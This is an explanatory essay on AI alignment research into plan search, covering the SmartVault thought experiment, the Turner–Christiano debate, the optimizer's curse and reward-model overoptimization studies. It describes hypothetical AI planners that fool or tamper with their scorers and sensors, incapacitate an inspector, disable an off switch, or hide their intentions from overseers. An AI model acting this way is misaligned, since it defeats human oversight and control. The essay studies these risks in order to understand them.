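# Could advanced AI be built without searching for high-scoring plans?

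## Planning by search, and the proposal to do without it

In artificial intelligence, planning means choosing what to do by first working out what different courses of action would lead to. A satellite navigation device, for example, uses a map with travel times to compare possible routes and proposes the quickest. Chess programs and delivery schedulers also plan in this way. Some researchers in AI alignment, the field that studies how to make AI systems do what people intend, think this kind of planning becomes dangerous once a system is capable enough, because the plan with the best rating may be one that nobody wanted. If they are right, an obvious response is not to build such systems. Whether that is practical depends on how much planning adds to a system's abilities, what other developers do, and whether training produces planning inside a network even if developers didn't design it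 in.

### Planners and policies

The navigation device, like any planner of this type, has three parts. Its *world model*, the map with the travel times, predicts the result of a plan. Its *scorer* rates that result, here by counting minutes. In other systems the scorer may be a trained model or a person, and some authors call it a grader, an evaluator or a utility function. Its *search* generates candidate plans, passes each through the world model and the scorer, and returns one that scored high. *Plan search* here means choosing a plan in this way.

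In symbols, let s be the present situation, p a plan, M(s, p) the result that the world model predicts, and S the score of a result. A planner that checks every plan picks

p* = argmax over p of S(M(s, p)),

where "argmax" stands for the plan that gives the largest value. Few real planners can check every plan. If ten actions are open at each step, there are 10^20 different plans of twenty steps. Working systems therefore look at a small share of the possibilities, usually with rules of thumb or trained networks to steer them towards promising ones, and take a high scorer from that share.

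A *policy* is a learned rule that goes from a situation directly to an action, written a = π(s). A commuter who turns left at the church every morning without comparing routes acts on something like a policy. Developers train policies mainly by reinforcement learning, which makes actions that led to reward more likely, or by imitation learning, which trains a system to reproduce recorded behaviour. A language model that has learned only to continue human text is a policy trained by imitation, since it takes in words and puts out a next word.

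The reward in reinforcement learning differs from the scorer in a planner. Trainers use the reward to adjust the network, and the finished policy can then act without computing a score for anything. But the word "policy" describes only inputs and outputs, so a large network might still represent several options internally, compare their likely results and select one, though no programmer wrote such a procedure. This is *learned planning*, as distinct from *explicit search*, which programmers write as a separate procedure.

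### The SmartVault

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report from the nonprofit Alignment Research Center (ARC), uses an imaginary planner to explain the danger. The planner is an AI system that operates the SmartVault, a building that protects a diamond from theft with many sensors and actuators (devices that a program can set in motion). The owner can watch the room through a camera but does not know how to operate all the actuators against a skilled thief, and so leaves that to the AI.

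The system's world model is a learned predictor that takes in camera footage and a possible sequence of actions, and outputs what the camera would show afterwards. People judge how good the outcome looks in these predicted videos, and a second model, the scorer, learns to predict their judgments. The system then searches over action sequences and carries out one whose predicted video the scorer rates highly. Christiano and colleagues ask the reader to imagine a brute-force search, which tries every sequence. A more realistic system might use learned heuristics or a tree search, which explores branching sequences of moves, but they do not think this changes the basic picture. The planner can also be a trained component, as in the recap of the example in *Some Hacky ELK Ideas*.

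People can follow the simplest action sequences from start to finish. For the many that are too complicated to follow, the judges have only the predicted video to go by. Suppose a complicated sequence ends with a convincing fake on the pedestal, or with a camera that shows a diamond whatever is in the room. Its video looks perfect, so it scores highly. No part of the machine has malfunctioned, since the predictor forecast the video correctly and the scorer was right that people would like it. But the score measured how the video looked, and the owner cared about the diamond. *Reward Learning* (Van Roy, 2025) illustrates the general problem with King Midas, who wished that everything he touched would turn to gold, and whose food and daughter turned to gold as a result.

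More cameras would help for a while, and cameras could watch one another. Christiano and colleagues do not want to depend on this, because it may fail against sufficiently sophisticated plans. They also think an owner who must keep adding sensors to protect the diamond from the vault's own AI is already in a dangerous position. Even a human inspector counts as a sensor in this sense. In the worst case, the AI incapacitates the inspector and writes the report itself.

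They also mention the simplest solution, which is to avoid AI systems that select incomprehensible plans by their predicted consequences. This would still allow planners whose plans people can follow and check. But they set this option aside at once because selecting incomprehensible plans this way might turn out to be very effective for powerful systems. There would then be strong incentives to build such systems, and someone might deploy one despite everybody's best efforts and at considerable risk.

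So Christiano and colleagues chose the main alternative to avoiding search, which is to keep it and repair the scorer. The predictor could forecast the misleading picture only by taking the tampering into account, so it already contains the information the judges lack. They want to train a "reporter", an extra output of the same network that answers questions such as whether the diamond is still in the room. But a reporter that states what a human viewer would believe can fit the training examples just as well as one that states what the predictor has inferred, and it would still approve the misleading picture. Christiano put the chance that a solution exists for the worst case at perhaps 50%.

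### The exchange of 2022

A year later, Turner and Baker (2022) objected to the search itself in *Don't design agents which exploit adversarial inputs*. They criticized designs in which one component proposes plans solely to get a high rating from a scorer, and designs that fix a scoring rule and take the maximum over all possible plans. They argued that both effectively search for plans that fool the scorer, and they did not expect anyone to find a scorer that could withstand this. Alex Turner wrote that his concern came partly from the vault example. In a footnote, he recalled having argued that a brute-force search over plans for the vault ends with everyone dead and the diamond gone, even if the reporter is honest. If he is right, ARC's fix to the scorer does not make the design safe.

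Paul Christiano replied in the comments that he understood Turner's advice as "just don't build AI systems that search for high-scoring plans". He thought this meant refusing to address the problem, which would be acceptable only under certain conditions. He also found the essay's arguments uncompelling, because it seemed to him to switch between a scorer in the real world, which the AI's actions can tamper with, and a scorer that rates plans inside the AI's own reasoning. Turner answered that his arguments concerned only the second kind, and that he would edit the essay to make this clearer.

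On the main point, Turner rejected the advice that Christiano had read into the essay. "I don't think we can or need to avoid planning per se," he wrote. He objected to building an AI that pursues high diamond ratings instead of one that values diamonds. In a December 2022 clarification, he added that someone who thinks of five ways to spend the day with his brother and picks the one that sounds most fun is not doing what the essay criticizes. That person uses a rating without making a high rating his goal. Turner did not claim to have a method that keeps the benefits of search and removes the risks, and he wrote that an AI with bad values would still kill.

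So no one in this exchange advocated doing without plan search. Christiano stated the proposal to say when it would be acceptable, and Turner disowned it. It still deserves a test, because ARC had put it aside out of worry about what might prove effective and what people might then do, and researchers can gather evidence on both.

Wei Dai, also commenting, argued that an AI that does not at least approximate maximization will lose a fair fight against one that does, for instance in economic competition from equal starting resources. Turner thought this was backwards, because a system that searches everything has to spend effort making its scorer robust to its own search. He thought it would do better to close off large parts of the space of plans, and said that he himself usually considered at most three plans at a sitting. Dai asked whether such a system isn't still maximizing over the plans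 it leaves open, and pointed out that people fall into cults and crazy ideologies after similarly limited search. Another commenter thought that human brains choose plans more or less by grading them, and that an artificial general intelligence that does not is infeasible. Turner deeply disagreed with the claim about brains.

Neither Dai nor Turner offered measurements on the question of competition, and they were partly talking about different things. Turner was mainly attacking a search through the whole space of plans, which no system can run in a rich environment. Dai was defending the best approximation that a system can run. An argument against exhaustive search may not apply to such approximations, and developers will be choosing among those.

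### Christiano's argument in steps

Christiano's comment is short and informal. Written out, with the section that tests each step in brackets, it goes like this:

1. Planning against a score is a useful ingredient of powerful AI systems. Christiano wrote only that people might use it, as explicit search or in learned form, but he went on to speak of its benefits, and the rest of the argument needs it to have some. ("Whether planning makes AI systems more capable")
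2. There are reasons to think that powerful systems which plan in this way would tend to disempower humanity. ("What goes wrong when plans are chosen by score")
3. Nobody yet has an algorithm that can safely take the place of planning. The nearest thing is a very similar search with a different scorer, one that gives the system no incentive to disempower people. ("Designs that replace or limit the search")
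4. Simply declining to build plan search might therefore be acceptable if planning turns out not to be effective after all, or if people can persuade one another to abstain because of the danger. ("Whether developers could agree not to build planners")
5. Abstaining is enough only if similar difficulties do not arise when AI systems learn planning internally. ("Whether networks learn to plan without being programmed to" and "Whether learned planning brings back the same dangers")
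6. Failing that, somebody has to work out how to capture the benefits of planning without the danger. ("When avoiding planning would work")

The word "planning" appears in all six steps, and it can mean anything from an exhaustive search to picking the better of two drafts. The argument changes depending on how broadly the word is defined, so the section "Which systems count as searching for high-scoring plans" comes before the tests.

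Christiano wrote that there was "currently" no safe substitute for plan search, so his claim covers only the time when he wrote it. He added that he would withdraw the comment if Turner's next essay contained a new way to get the benefits of search without the risks. If a good substitute existed, developers would give up little by not using plan search.

In the original, the condition about learned planning is in brackets directly after the words about persuading people, so it reads most naturally as applying only to persuasion. On that reading, avoiding planning is acceptable if planning is ineffective, or if people abstain from it and networks do not bring the danger back by learning to plan on their own. This works if "ineffective" covers every kind of planning, because training is unlikely to produce a procedure that does not help. It fails if explicit search adds little to a large network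 but the network does well by planning internally. The programmers' search would then be ineffective and nobody would need persuading to leave it out, but the danger could still be there. The condition about learned planning therefore has to apply to both cases, ineffectiveness and persuasion.

Christiano and colleagues had already sketched in 2021 how this could happen in the vault. The predictor only has to forecast video, but training might leave inside it a smaller model of the world and a procedure that uses this model to compare ways of working towards a good forecast and picks the most promising. In that case, removing the search over the vault's actions would still leave a planner inside the predictor. The researchers said they had very little idea how hard it would be to get honest answers from such a network, and they expected that the methods they could recommend at the time would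 almost certainly break down for large enough models that optimize internally.

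## Which systems count as searching for high-scoring plans

Avoiding plan search requires recognizing it, and published definitions disagree about what to look for. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) defines an optimizer as a system that searches internally through possible outputs, policies, plans or strategies for ones that score high on an explicitly represented objective function. Under this definition, behaviour alone does not determine whether a system is an optimizer. A bottle cap keeps water in the bottle very reliably, but it is not an optimizer because it runs no search. Its designer did the searching earlier, when looking for a shape that would work.

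This definition is too broad for plan search because it leaves out consequences. An algorithm that looks for good network weights counts just as much as one that looks for good chess moves. The definition is also too narrow, because a planner may have no explicit objective function. People plan trips without one, as far as anybody knows. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) uses a looser notion, "agentic planning", in which a planner uses a model of how its actions cause outcomes to select actions whose outcomes rate highly on some criteria. A system can use any algorithm that comes close enough to this for the description to predict the system's behaviour.

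### Four marks and three matters of degree

Taking prediction from Carlsmith and the search through candidates from Hubinger and colleagues gives a working definition with four marks:

1. There are at least two candidate courses of action before the system commits itself to one.
2. Something in the system predicts what each candidate would lead to.
3. Each candidate gets a score on the same scale, or at least a place in one ranking.
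4. The score decides which candidate the system carries out or recommends.

A system that has candidates, scores, selection and prediction does plan search in the full sense. Many real systems have only three of these, and the missing one is usually prediction. If the definition didn't require prediction, it would cover most neural networks. For example, a program that identifies birds in photographs scores every species and outputs the one with the highest score. It has candidates, scores and selection, but it isn't choosing a course of action, and its scores don't depend on what would happen if it named one bird or another.

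Even systems with all four marks vary enormously in how much they search. They differ most obviously in how many candidates they consider. If a system draws n candidates at random and keeps the best by its own score, that candidate will on average outrank n/(n + 1) of everything the generator could have produced. That is about 94% for 16 candidates and 99.9999% for a million. Plans also differ in length, from a single move to thousands of steps.

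The third difference is the breadth of the action space, meaning how many options the system has at each step. A chess player has about 30 legal moves in a typical position. A language model that writes a 500-token answer from a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) is choosing among roughly 10^2,349 possible texts, even if the whole answer counts as one action. In *Don't align agents to evaluations of plans* (2022), Alex Turner (TurnTrout) discussed systems that pick single actions by predicted human approval. He expected little trouble from inputs that fool the scorer when there are only a few possible actions, but he expected a smart system to find and exploit such inputs when an action can be a three-paragraph description in English. A rule that limits the number of steps would therefore miss a long plan that the system writes out in a single step.

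Turner also granted that choosing the highest-scoring plan is harmless when the designers have already decided what that plan will be. For example, a scorer could give 1 to sitting on a chair and chewing gum in one exact way, and 0 to every other plan, so that the search returns the plan the designers specified. He objects to searches meant to find good plans that their designers could not have specified.

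### Eight cases

| System | Candidates | Prediction | Common score | Score decides | Plan search? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess engine with tree search | Very many | Yes, move by move | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Chess network that rates each legal move once | About 30 | Only inside the score | Yes | Yes | Borderline |
| Language model, best of 16 answers kept | 16 | Inside the score, if at all | Yes | Yes | Borderline; yes if the scorer works out where each plan would lead |
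| Policy from reinforcement learning that considers one action | One | No | No | No | No |
| Model that imitates people who plan | One | No | No | No | No |
| Written reasoning that compares three options | Three | Yes, in words | A rough ranking | If the action follows from it | Yes, on a small scale |
| Evolutionary program that mutates and scores code | Many | Tests take its place | Yes | Yes | Only if the code is a strategy for acting |
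| Person choosing among AI proposals | A few | By the person | The person's preference | Yes | Yes, for person and AI together |

A chess engine is the clearest case of a system that searches for high-scoring plans. It plays through possible continuations, evaluates the resulting positions and uses those values to score the moves that lead to them. Carlsmith counts DeepMind's board-game program AlphaZero as an agentic planner, along with its successor MuZero, which learns its own model of the game. The range of these plans is narrow, and AlphaZero can consider only what happens on the board.

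A chess network with its tree search removed scores each legal move once and plays the one with the highest score. If the score estimates the chance of winning, it is a kind of prediction, but the program doesn't work out positions several moves ahead. Such networks can play strong chess, so it matters whether they count as searching. "Without search" fairly describes the program, but the network itself might still represent later moves while it computes the score.

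The best-of-16 system has the same features of search as the chess network and about half as many candidates, but it deserves more caution because each answer may contain a long plan. Christiano's examples of planning included generating several plans and picking the best. If the answers are jokes and the scorer rates how funny they are, however, the system is selecting but hardly planning. A scorer that works through what would happen if somebody followed each answer would add the missing feature.

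A policy trained by reinforcement learning that considers only one action has no alternatives to choose from. Like the bottle cap, it is a product of optimization, and it does not count as searching unless it has learned to plan internally, which its behaviour may not reveal. Carlsmith left this question open for AlphaStar, a DeepMind program that carries out long, flexible strategies in the video game StarCraft. He could not tell how far it represents the long-term results of its actions.

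A model can produce excellent plans by imitation, without searching for them. For example, a model trained on thousands of business plans can write another like them. The people who wrote the originals may have compared alternatives, but the model only has to continue the text in the same manner. Carlsmith excludes a system that merely generates plans this way, unless it does so in order to select outputs that promote its own objectives. The exclusion no longer applies if the easiest way to imitate a planner's conclusions is to repeat the planner's comparison of alternatives.

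Written reasoning can contain such a comparison. A model asked to fix a failing server may write down three repairs, say what each would probably do, rank them and carry out the top-ranked one. This is plan search with three candidates, provided the ranking decides the action. If the model had already chosen a repair and the comparison didn't affect that choice, the fourth mark is missing.

An evolutionary program changes pieces of code at random, tests the variants and keeps those with the best results. It measures how the code performs instead of predicting it. Natural evolution also tests variants in the world, and a forum post, *I used to define “agent” as “both a searcher and a controller”*, contrasts this with humans, who control things by searching repeatedly. If the code sorts a list, the program is searching for a tool rather than a plan. If the code controls a trading account and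 the tests simulate a market, each variant is a strategy and the simulation predicts its consequences, so all four marks are present.

The last case depends on where one draws the boundary of the system. If an AI suggests four ways to run a clinic, and the manager predicts how each would turn out, scores them and picks one, the two together are searching for a high-scoring plan, though only the manager compares the options. If the AI first drafted a thousand proposals and showed the four it expected the manager to like most, it also did a much larger search itself.

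### Five places where search can sit

In these cases, search occurs in different parts of a system and its surroundings, so a developer who wanted to avoid building search would have to do something different in each.

Training is itself a search, in which an algorithm adjusts a network's weights step by step to reduce a measured error. Hubinger and colleagues class such algorithms as optimizers. Banning this kind of search would end machine learning, and nobody in the debate proposes doing so. Turner explicitly exempts watching a system act and grading it to decide its reward.

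Search can also run in a program around the model. In *AI Agents Should be Regulated*, Osogami (2025) distinguishes language models that control an agent by their own reasoning from designs in which an outside controller divides up the task, has the model solve the parts and combines the results into a plan. That controller may use best-of-n, tree search or general-purpose planning software. This kind of search is the simplest to rule out, because programmers can leave out the controller and an inspector can confirm its absence by reading the code. But a developer who leaves it out cannot stop others from adding one to their own products, since any customer who can request 16 answers can write a few lines of code to keep the best one.

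When a model reasons in writing, its search may not be a separate procedure that developers could delete. *Agentic Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, a survey of language-model agents by Arunkumar, Gangadharan and Buyya (2026), formally describes a cycle in which the model samples a reasoning text based on what it remembers and observes, then samples an action that depends on that text. The text may be a simple chain of thought or a structured plan, and some designs use a tree search over possible futures at this stage. To keep search out of a chain of thought, developers would have to train the model not to weigh alternatives, or have a monitor interrupt it when it does. This would also prevent a good deal of ordinary careful thinking.

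Learned planning would happen in the network's activations, the numbers it computes on the way to an output, so developers could not prevent it by leaving out planning code. The rule would have to become "do not train networks that learn to plan" or "do not use networks that have learned to plan". Developers could follow the first only if they knew which kinds of training produce planning, and the second only if they had a test for it. Hubinger and colleagues thought it might be possible to prevent learned optimizers from arising, but wrote in 2019 that the conditions under which they arise were very poorly understood. To illustrate what a learned optimizer might look like, they used TreeQN, a network whose designers built in a tree search over a learned internal representation of the game. They imagined an ordinary network learning something similar by itself.

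The people who use a system may do the searching too. Forbidding this would require the clinic manager to accept the first proposal, which would remove a human check on the AI. Search is harder to notice when it is spread across many people. Osogami points out that several organizations may run the same agent with a randomized tree search, perhaps without knowing of one another. As the number of organizations grows, it becomes more likely that one run finds the best solution, and also that one finds a loophole with disastrous results. If the others then copy whatever appeared to work, the organizations have together carried out a best-of-n selection, even though no single program does so.

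These places can affect one another. Osogami describes agents in which a slow, deliberate part works out a plan and a fast part then learns to do similar tasks without planning. A ban on search while the system is running would still allow the fast part's learned behavior, even though that behavior came from search.

### Optimization, goals and autonomy

People often use "planner", "optimizer", "goal-directed" and "autonomous" as though they came to the same thing. They come apart quite easily in simple examples:

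- A program that adjusts a line until it fits some data is optimizing. It has no plans to compare and no aim beyond the calculation, and it does nothing in the world.
- A patient who wants to recover and simply does what the doctor says has a goal. She compares no treatments, makes no attempt to find the best one and does not act on her own initiative.
- An irrigation timer that waters a garden all summer while the owners are away acts autonomously, with no goal of its own and nothing to optimize.
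- A navigation device searches for high-scoring plans. It takes no step by itself and has no desire to arrive.

The last example is less clear-cut than the others, because plan search is a kind of optimization and always uses a criterion. In a 2021 AXRP podcast interview, Evan Hubinger argued that once a model selects among possibilities by some criterion, the criterion has become "an objective of sorts", since so much selection goes into satisfying it. In this limited sense the navigation device does have an objective, a short travel time, but it lacks a lasting one that would make it resist being switched off halfway. It is uncertain whether search in a more capable system leads to lasting and coherent objectives. Hubinger and colleagues assumed in their 2019 paper that search gives enough structure to expect coherent objectives, but added in a footnote that it was unclear whether search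 is necessary or sufficient for them.

*Selection vs Control* (Demski, 2019) responds that that paper left out an important distinction. A selection process can try many options and output the best, while a control process gets only one path through the world and has to steer as it goes. Demski's main example of control is a heat-seeking missile, which may track its target with a simple model of the world and calculate its course from formulas, without searching. A plant does complicated things in a complicated environment with no visible representation of a target. A chess program combines selection and control, because it can't take back its moves in the game but chooses each one by comparing possible moves internally.

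Avoiding search would still leave powerful controllers. Demski thought that a system without internal selection might still powerfully steer towards something its makers did not want, and that the results could be severe. He did not expect such a system to explicitly plan a treacherous turn, in which a system behaves well until it can safely stop, but he cautioned that nobody understood learned optimizers well enough to be confident of this. He also said that the best known way to build very powerful controllers is to put search inside them, so controllers without it might be weaker.

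Limits on autonomy cover a different set of systems. Osogami proposes to regulate agents by how many actions they may take in a row on their own, regardless of how they were built. In its simplest form, the rule allows T consecutive actions if people know that sequences of up to T − 1 carry very low risk. It would stop a policy that never compares plans from running unattended for too long, but it would allow an enormous search that ends in a single recommendation. Osogami assumes that individual actions are harmless under normal conditions because people can identify the harmful ones and exclude them during development. This assumption is reasonable for a fixed list of actions, but much less so when one action can be a page of instructions, for the reason Turner gave about three-paragraph descriptions.

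### Using a scorer and aiming at a high score

Turner's distinction between using a rating and making a high rating the goal is independent of the distinctions above. He imagines a mother who can choose what her son, who is in trouble at school, will care about. In one version the boy cares about working hard and behaving well, while in the other he cares about doing things that his mother would evaluate as working hard and behaving well. The second boy has a reason to look for anything that would make her rate him highly, including things that merely fool her. She doesn't have to be present, since he can look for weaknesses in his own model of her.

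Turner calls the second boy a grader-optimizer because high ratings motivate his planning. The first boy may also rate a few plans and take the best, like the man choosing how to spend a day with his brother. Both boys do plan search by the four marks, so someone who looked only at the candidates, the scores and the choice could miss the difference between them.

Grader-optimizers are hard to distinguish from other planners when the planner optimizes its plans vigorously. Turner sketched a diamond-valuing program that repeatedly samples a change to its current plan, predicts the consequences and keeps the change if it expects more diamonds. A commenter asked why this program was not a grader-optimizer, since its changes seemed to serve only to raise the evaluator's output. Turner replied that the source of the changes matters. Training for diamonds would tune the program to suggest plans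 about diamonds, whereas training for high evaluations would tune it to suggest ways of attacking the evaluator. He admitted that he was still somewhat confused about the exact distinction. The commenter was not persuaded that the added detail changed any conclusions.

Another reader gave Turner a case in which the well-meaning boy reads some popular neuroscience, concludes that an operation would make him more hard-working, asks a friend to perform it and dies. Turner accepted that this could happen. The boy overrated a plan, but he had not searched for plans that he would overrate, and Turner thinks intelligent people try to avoid searching for such plans.

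That answer is convincing for a person who considers three or four ideas in an afternoon. It is weaker for the loop, which keeps any change that raises the predicted number of diamonds, whether the plan has improved or the prediction is wrong. Having real diamonds as its goal does not let the program detect those errors, so over enough rounds it can accumulate many of them without trying to fool anyone.

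## What goes wrong when plans are chosen by score

Errors build up in that loop because of the *optimizer's curse*, the tendency of the top-scored option to be overrated when scores are imperfect. A short calculation shows how much harm this does.

### The optimizer's curse in numbers

Suppose each plan has a true value V, and its score is U = V + X, where X is the scorer's error. Let V and X be independent and standard normal, so that each follows a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Across all plans, the errors average zero. Among plans with high scores they don't, because a plan can score well by being good or by getting a lucky error, and most plans at the top have had some of both. The average true value of a plan with score u is

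u × Var(V) / (Var(V) + Var(X)),

which is u/2 when the variances are equal.

If the plans' true values and the scoring errors are independent and normally distributed, each with a standard deviation of 1, the scores have a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.41. The highest of 10 standard normal draws averages 1.54, so the best of 10 plans scores about 2.2. The highest of 1,000 draws averages 3.24, so the best of 1,000 plans scores about 4.6. In both cases, half of the winning score is error on average. Searching 1,000 plans instead of 10 therefore raises the error in the winner's score from 1.1 to 2.3, but it raises the winner's true value by the same amount, so more search still helps. It helps less when the scorer is less accurate. If the errors are spread three times as widely as the true values, the best of 1,000 plans scores about 10 but has a true value of about 1.

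Someone who knows both variances can correct the scores by halving them. This removes the disappointment but doesn't change the ranking, so the same plan wins. Turner also pointed out that the correction depends on knowing the variances accurately, and that a search over a very wide space will find places where the assumed variances are wrong.

More search keeps helping in this example because large errors are so rare. A plan that scores 10 is about 70 billion times as likely to have 5 points of value and 5 of error as to have no value and 10 points of error. If errors are *heavy-tailed*, meaning that the probability of extreme errors falls more slowly than any exponential curve, a very high score usually comes from one enormous error. To imitate this, suppose the scorer malfunctions on one plan in a thousand, regardless of the plan's value, and adds a random bonus of up to a million points.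 If the set contains any such plans, one of them will almost certainly win, and its true value will on average be zero, the same as for a plan picked at random.

| Plans considered | Winner's score, normal errors | Winner's true value, normal errors | Winner's true value, scorer that sometimes breaks down |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.2 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| 100 | 3.5 | 1.8 | 1.6 |
| 1,000 | 4.6 | 2.3 | 0.8 |
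| 10,000 | 5.4 | 2.7 | 0.0 |

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proved general results of this kind for a process that accepts only plans scoring above a threshold, as that threshold rises without limit. If the errors are independent of true value and have sufficiently heavier tails, the average true value of the accepted plans falls to that of an unselected plan. If the errors are independent and light-tailed, and true value has no upper bound, the average grows without limit.

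Kwa and colleagues examined two open-source scorers for language-model answers, with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters, to see which case applies in practice. The scores looked light-tailed, apart from an ambiguous result for the larger scorer on random text. This suggests that the errors are light-tailed too, but Kwa and colleagues expect that real errors are not independent of true value. In the SmartVault, for example, the plans with the largest errors are the ones that tamper with the camera, and the diamond may be gone in those same plans. Selecting hard for score could then give a worse result than picking a plan at random.

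### Over-optimizing a learned scorer

Experiments on this effect need a measure of how strongly a system has selected. For best-of-n there is an exact one. Place every possible answer on a scale q from 0 to 1 according to the share of answers that it outranks. An ordinary draw is equally likely to fall anywhere on the scale, while the best of n draws has density n·q^(n−1). The Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one distribution has moved from another, is the average of log(n·q^(n−1)) over the selected answers. Since log q averages −1/n among them, the result is

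KL = log n − (n − 1)/n.

With natural logarithms, this gives 1.4 for 10 candidates, 5.9 for 1,000 and 10.0 for 60,000. Selection measured this way grows slowly, while the computation required grows in proportion to n.

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used this measure in an experiment with models of the GPT-3 generation. Because human judgments are expensive, they used a scorer with 6 billion parameters instead and treated its ratings as the truth. They trained smaller scorers, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on pairs of answers ranked by the large one. They then optimized a language model's answers against the smaller scorers, using best-of-n or reinforcement learning, and checked the results with the large scorer.

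The true score rose and then fell. For best-of-n, the gain followed the formula d(α − βd), where d is the square root of the KL divergence and α and β depend on the scorer. The gain therefore peaks at d = α/(2β). Gao and colleagues found this formula with searches of up to 1,000 candidates, and it correctly predicted the gain with up to 60,000. Larger scorers and more training data gave better results.

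Independent normal errors cannot explain the fall, because with such errors more selection always helps on average. Gao and colleagues attributed it mainly to answers unlike those the scorer had learned from. For example, if longer answers were always better in the training data, the scorer may keep rewarding length far beyond the point where it helps. The researchers did not think their models could deliberately manipulate a scorer, and warned that the trends might no longer hold once models could.

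*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found the same pattern in methods that adjust a language model directly from people's choices, without training a separate scorer. Quality, as judged by GPT-4, still followed the formula that Gao and colleagues had fitted for reinforcement learning. Leaving out the separate scorer therefore doesn't prevent over-optimization.

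Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, studied how much selection a given amount of human feedback can support. They used a 70-billion-parameter model in place of human judges and trained scorers on between 600 and 300,000 of its choices. In their theory, the achievable gain grows no faster than the square root of either the KL divergence or the logarithm of the number of comparisons, whichever is smaller. Going from a thousand comparisons to a million would therefore raise the limit set by feedback by only about 40%. Their measurements closely fitted the square-root-of-log curve, though a plain logarithm sometimes fitted about as well when the choices were noisy. They have not yet tested this with human judges, but if it carries over, developers will need vastly more feedback to benefit from searching harder against a learned scorer.

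### Turner's argument

In these experiments, too much selection produces a bad answer to a prompt. Turner expects much worse from a capable system that searches over plans for acting in the world. His argument begins with what motivates the system. At first, the boy who cares about his mother's evaluations behaves just like the boy who cares about hard work. As the first boy learns to predict her better, he notices that her crush on the gym teacher makes her overrate afternoons spent near the gym, and his schoolwork suffers. Eventually he works out that his model of her would output a rating of ten million for some meaningless scribble on a blackboard.

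The scribble can be among his options only if the space of plans is very large, and that space grows exponentially with the number of steps. Turner considered a scorer made of enhanced humans who think for 5,000 years about how many diamonds a plan would produce. He argued that the possible plans include a long sequence of commands that impairs these people's thinking and makes them write down a huge number.

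The argument also depends on developers not finding a scorer without such weaknesses. Turner was about 95% confident that nobody will train one that is secure against a planner of equal intelligence, and about 90% confident even if the scorer is somewhat smarter than the planner. Judging a plan is normally easier than inventing one, but Turner thinks this advantage disappears when the planner knows how the scorer works and designs plans to exploit it. He expects the same failure for goals as simple as petting dogs or planting flowers, so he blames the design rather than the complexity of human values.

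An exhaustive search will choose a misleading plan if one outscores every honest plan. A limited search has to come across such a plan first. If one candidate in a trillion fools the scorer, a best-of-1,000 search has about a one-in-a-billion chance of including one. A generator that has learned what raises scores could make such plans far more common among its candidates. The argument against choosing plans by score is therefore much stronger for a system that works out how to get a high score than for one that compares a few ordinary proposals.

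Christiano had distinguished a scorer in the world from one inside the system's own reasoning. If the scorer is a person with an approval button, a planner can threaten that person, and a planner with more freedom to act has more ways to do so. A scorer inside the system can still make mistakes, but Christiano saw no connection between those mistakes and either how open-ended the task is or how dangerous the actions are.

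Turner replied that open-ended tasks are harder to score because more can happen in them. He thought a real-world situation that plays on a rater's insecurities would be far easier to produce than a position in the video game Dota 2 that emotionally manipulates the rater. This answers Christiano's point about open-endedness, but it is less relevant to whether the AI's actions would be dangerous. A boy who scribbles on a blackboard for an imaginary ten million points hurts nobody. Turner did describe a worse possibility, in which the highest-scoring plan includes building a second AI to persuade the scorer. But most errors in an internal scorer need not lead to anything like that, so someone arguing that catastrophe is likely would also need to explain why high-scoring plans would be harmful.

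### Power as a means to almost any end

Alignment researchers say the reason is that plans for very different goals can share the same useful steps. Suppose an AI system runs a warehouse and scores each plan by the chance that an order leaves on time. There is a 5% chance that the staff will switch the system off halfway through, and otherwise the order always leaves on time. The system could disable the switch first, which removes that risk but has a 1% chance of making the order late. Leaving the switch alone scores 0.95, and disabling it scores 0.99. Disabling it scores higher even though nobody gave the system a goal of surviving, and the scores would be the same whether the order contained vaccines or garden furniture. Gaining money, extra computers or influence over people can raise a plan's score in a similar way.

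Disabling the switch really does make delivery more likely, so better predictions would not prevent this failure, but a scorer that gave enough weight to human control would. A system can fail this way only if its world model includes the switch and it can somehow affect it, and neither is true of a chess engine.

In 2026 Steven Byrnes, an alignment researcher who studies how the human brain produces compassion, argued more broadly that artificial general intelligence that chooses its actions by reinforcement learning or search would tend to be ruthless and indifferent to human life. Such algorithms maximize a function that somebody has to write as code, and he thinks nobody knows how to write one about the real world that would turn out well if ruthlessly maximized. He cited an evolutionary program that learned to win five-in-a-row on an infinite board by playing so far away that the opposing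 program crashed. A more capable system would find similarly unexpected strategies in the real world, including ways to stop people from turning it off.

Byrnes comes closer than anyone else in the 2022 exchange to saying that AI shouldn't be built this way. He wants nobody to build general intelligence using reinforcement learning and search until there is a much better plan for making it friendly. His argument mostly doesn't apply to large language models, because he thinks most of what they do still comes from imitating human text.

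He took up several objections:

- A clever system would understand what its programmers meant. Byrnes answered that understanding an intention does not create a wish to fulfil it. If aliens told us that they had designed us to eat our children, we would not start doing so.
- Developers can correct bad behaviour when they see it. A capable planner would expect this and hide its intentions, he replied, and researchers have watched such algorithms misbehave for decades without finding a general cure.
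- A trained model could supply the scores, so that nobody has to write down what is good. Byrnes expects hard optimization against a learned model to end in something bizarre, much as images that maximize a classifier's output look like nothing in nature.
- Real systems do not maximize their reward perfectly. Ruthless people make mistakes too, he answered, and a system that wants a mixture of paperclips and staples is no safer than one that wants only paperclips.

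The human brain is the hardest case for Byrnes's argument, because he believes it also chooses actions by reinforcement learning and search, yet he accepts that people are not ruthless all the time. He attributes this to an unusual reward function that nobody has yet reproduced, so he calls the approach terrifying rather than certainly fatal and thinks a solution probably exists. The fall that Gao and colleagues measured gives some experimental support to his claim about learned scorers. But the same experiments show improvement before the fall, so they do not establish that every useful amount of optimization is dangerous.

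*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) tries to calculate how much a designer would have to specify. They imagine a humanoid robot run by an untrained network, which falls over and lies there harmlessly. A superintelligent robot that maximizes some arbitrary function of its camera images would rearrange the world into whatever scores highest. In their model, catastrophe comes from pursuing the wrong outcome with great competence rather than from incompetence.

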